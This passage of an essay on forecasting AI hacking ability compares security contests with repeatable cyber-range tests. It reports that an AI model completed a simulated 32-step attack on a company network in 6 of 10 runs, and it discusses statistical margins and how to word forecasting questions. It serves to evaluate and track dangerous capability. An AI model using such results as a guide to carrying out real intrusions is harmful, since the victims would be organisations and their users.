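If an AI system found 60 of 63 planted flaws at a future contest, that would be good evidence that it could search source code thoroughly, because the organisers would know what it missed. But thoroughness matters more to defenders, who want to find every serious flaw in a program, than to attackers, who may need just one. An increase from 86% to 95% of planted flaws found would be valuable to a maintainer but might make little difference to a criminal. To learn about attackers, a forecaster would want to know whether the system could turn its crashes into exploits, which the AI Cyber Challenge didn't test.

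A full win against a current phone at Pwn2Own supports a much stronger conclusion, that somebody had an exploit that day which would have worked against other people with the same phone and settings. If an AI team had found and built it unaided, that would be direct evidence that AI can do one of the hardest parts of an advanced attack. A question writer who wants to track this danger could therefore ask when the first confirmed win by an AI team will happen, but a year without one isn't reassuring, for the same reasons that an unclaimed prize is weak evidence of security.

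Puzzles support narrower claims. An AI team that solves all 52 challenges at an open event has shown it can do many small, separate jobs quickly, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does or breaking a badly designed cipher. Real attackers do similar jobs, and a beginner with such a system could do work that used to need a specialist. But organisers design the puzzles to be solvable, and the targets don't fight back, unlike the opponents in the CyberArena project.

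The DEF CON final does have live opponents, so a top-three place there would be better evidence of skill under pressure. But it would be weaker evidence of skill at finding flaws, because a team can copy the attacks that others use against it.

None of these results shows that an AI could carry out a whole attack on an organisation. An attacker has to choose a victim, get in, move from one machine to the next and avoid being noticed, often for weeks. The collegiate defence contests use whole networks, but Claude's job was to protect one.

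### Contests or repeatable tests

Evaluators can test longer attacks on simulated networks. The UK's AI Security Institute uses "cyber ranges", models of small company networks that the AI can already access when the test starts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes one range, "The Last Ones", as a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours. A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for an earlier version. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

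The main advantage of a test like this over a contest is that it can be repeated, but ten runs leave a wide margin of error. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of finishing "The Last Ones", the earlier one would succeed three times or fewer in about 27% of ten-run tests, and the newer one would succeed six times or more in about 26%. The improvement is probably real, given other signs of progress, but ten runs of each version don't establish it by themselves.

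Evaluators can also give the same task to each new model to estimate a rate of progress. AISI reports that its estimates for cyber tasks are close to those of METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks models can complete by how long the tasks take people. METR's figure implies that this length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or about sevenfold growth in a year. Contests can't produce such an estimate because the puzzles, the opponents and often the rules change between editions.

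A fixed test eventually becomes too easy, however. The Decoder reports that the newest models had already saturated AISI's test environment, and had departed so far from the earlier trend that reliable forecasting was becoming uncertain. A question about whether the next leading model will complete "The Last Ones" at least once is almost certain to resolve yes, and the answer won't show how much better the model is. Entrants can also reach a contest's maximum score, as happened at BSidesSF, but the organisers can write harder challenges for the next year, and any team can lose a final between strong teams.

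The ranges are also easier than real networks in important ways. AISI says they lack active defenders and defensive tools, and do not penalize the AI for setting off alerts. An AI that completes a range might be caught within an hour at a well-run company. The DEF CON final has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because its human defenders are excellent but its services are invented for a game.

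Questions about repeatable tests need careful wording as well. Manifold's question on the Cybench benchmark allows up to ten attempts per task. If a system has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten. The same system could score about 20% on a set of such tasks with one attempt at each, or about 89% with ten. The question also allows scores to be adjusted or disqualified if there is evidence that a model trained on the answers. That is sensible for a benchmark whose tasks are public, but the phrase "substantially increased performance" leaves the resolver to judge how large an increase counts as substantial. A live contest with new challenges largely avoids that problem.

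The evaluator may stop publishing, change the range or lose early access to new models. Contest organisers also cancel events and rewrite rules, so neither kind of source can be relied on over several years. A question about AISI's results therefore needs the same provisions for corrections and replacements as one about DEF CON.

A repeatable test is usually better for measuring how quickly AI is improving or how reliably it can perform a certain attack, while a contest is better for comparing AI with skilled people on tasks that neither has seen before. To get some of the advantages of both, an organiser could let several copies of an agent attempt a contest's new challenges privately while people compete, much as Lee and colleagues did when they entered six systems through a single account. Reporting each run separately would show both how the agent compares with the human teams and how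 much luck affects its score.

When no single question is enough, Metaculus suggests asking a series of specific ones. For hacking, a forecaster could ask whether the organisers will admit AI teams to the 2027 final, whether one will compete, whether one will finish in the top three, and whether any model will complete a named AISI range in at least nine of ten runs by the same date. If the range question resolves yes and no AI team competes at DEF CON, the absence of an AI team from the top three would reflect who entered the contest more than the limits of AI.
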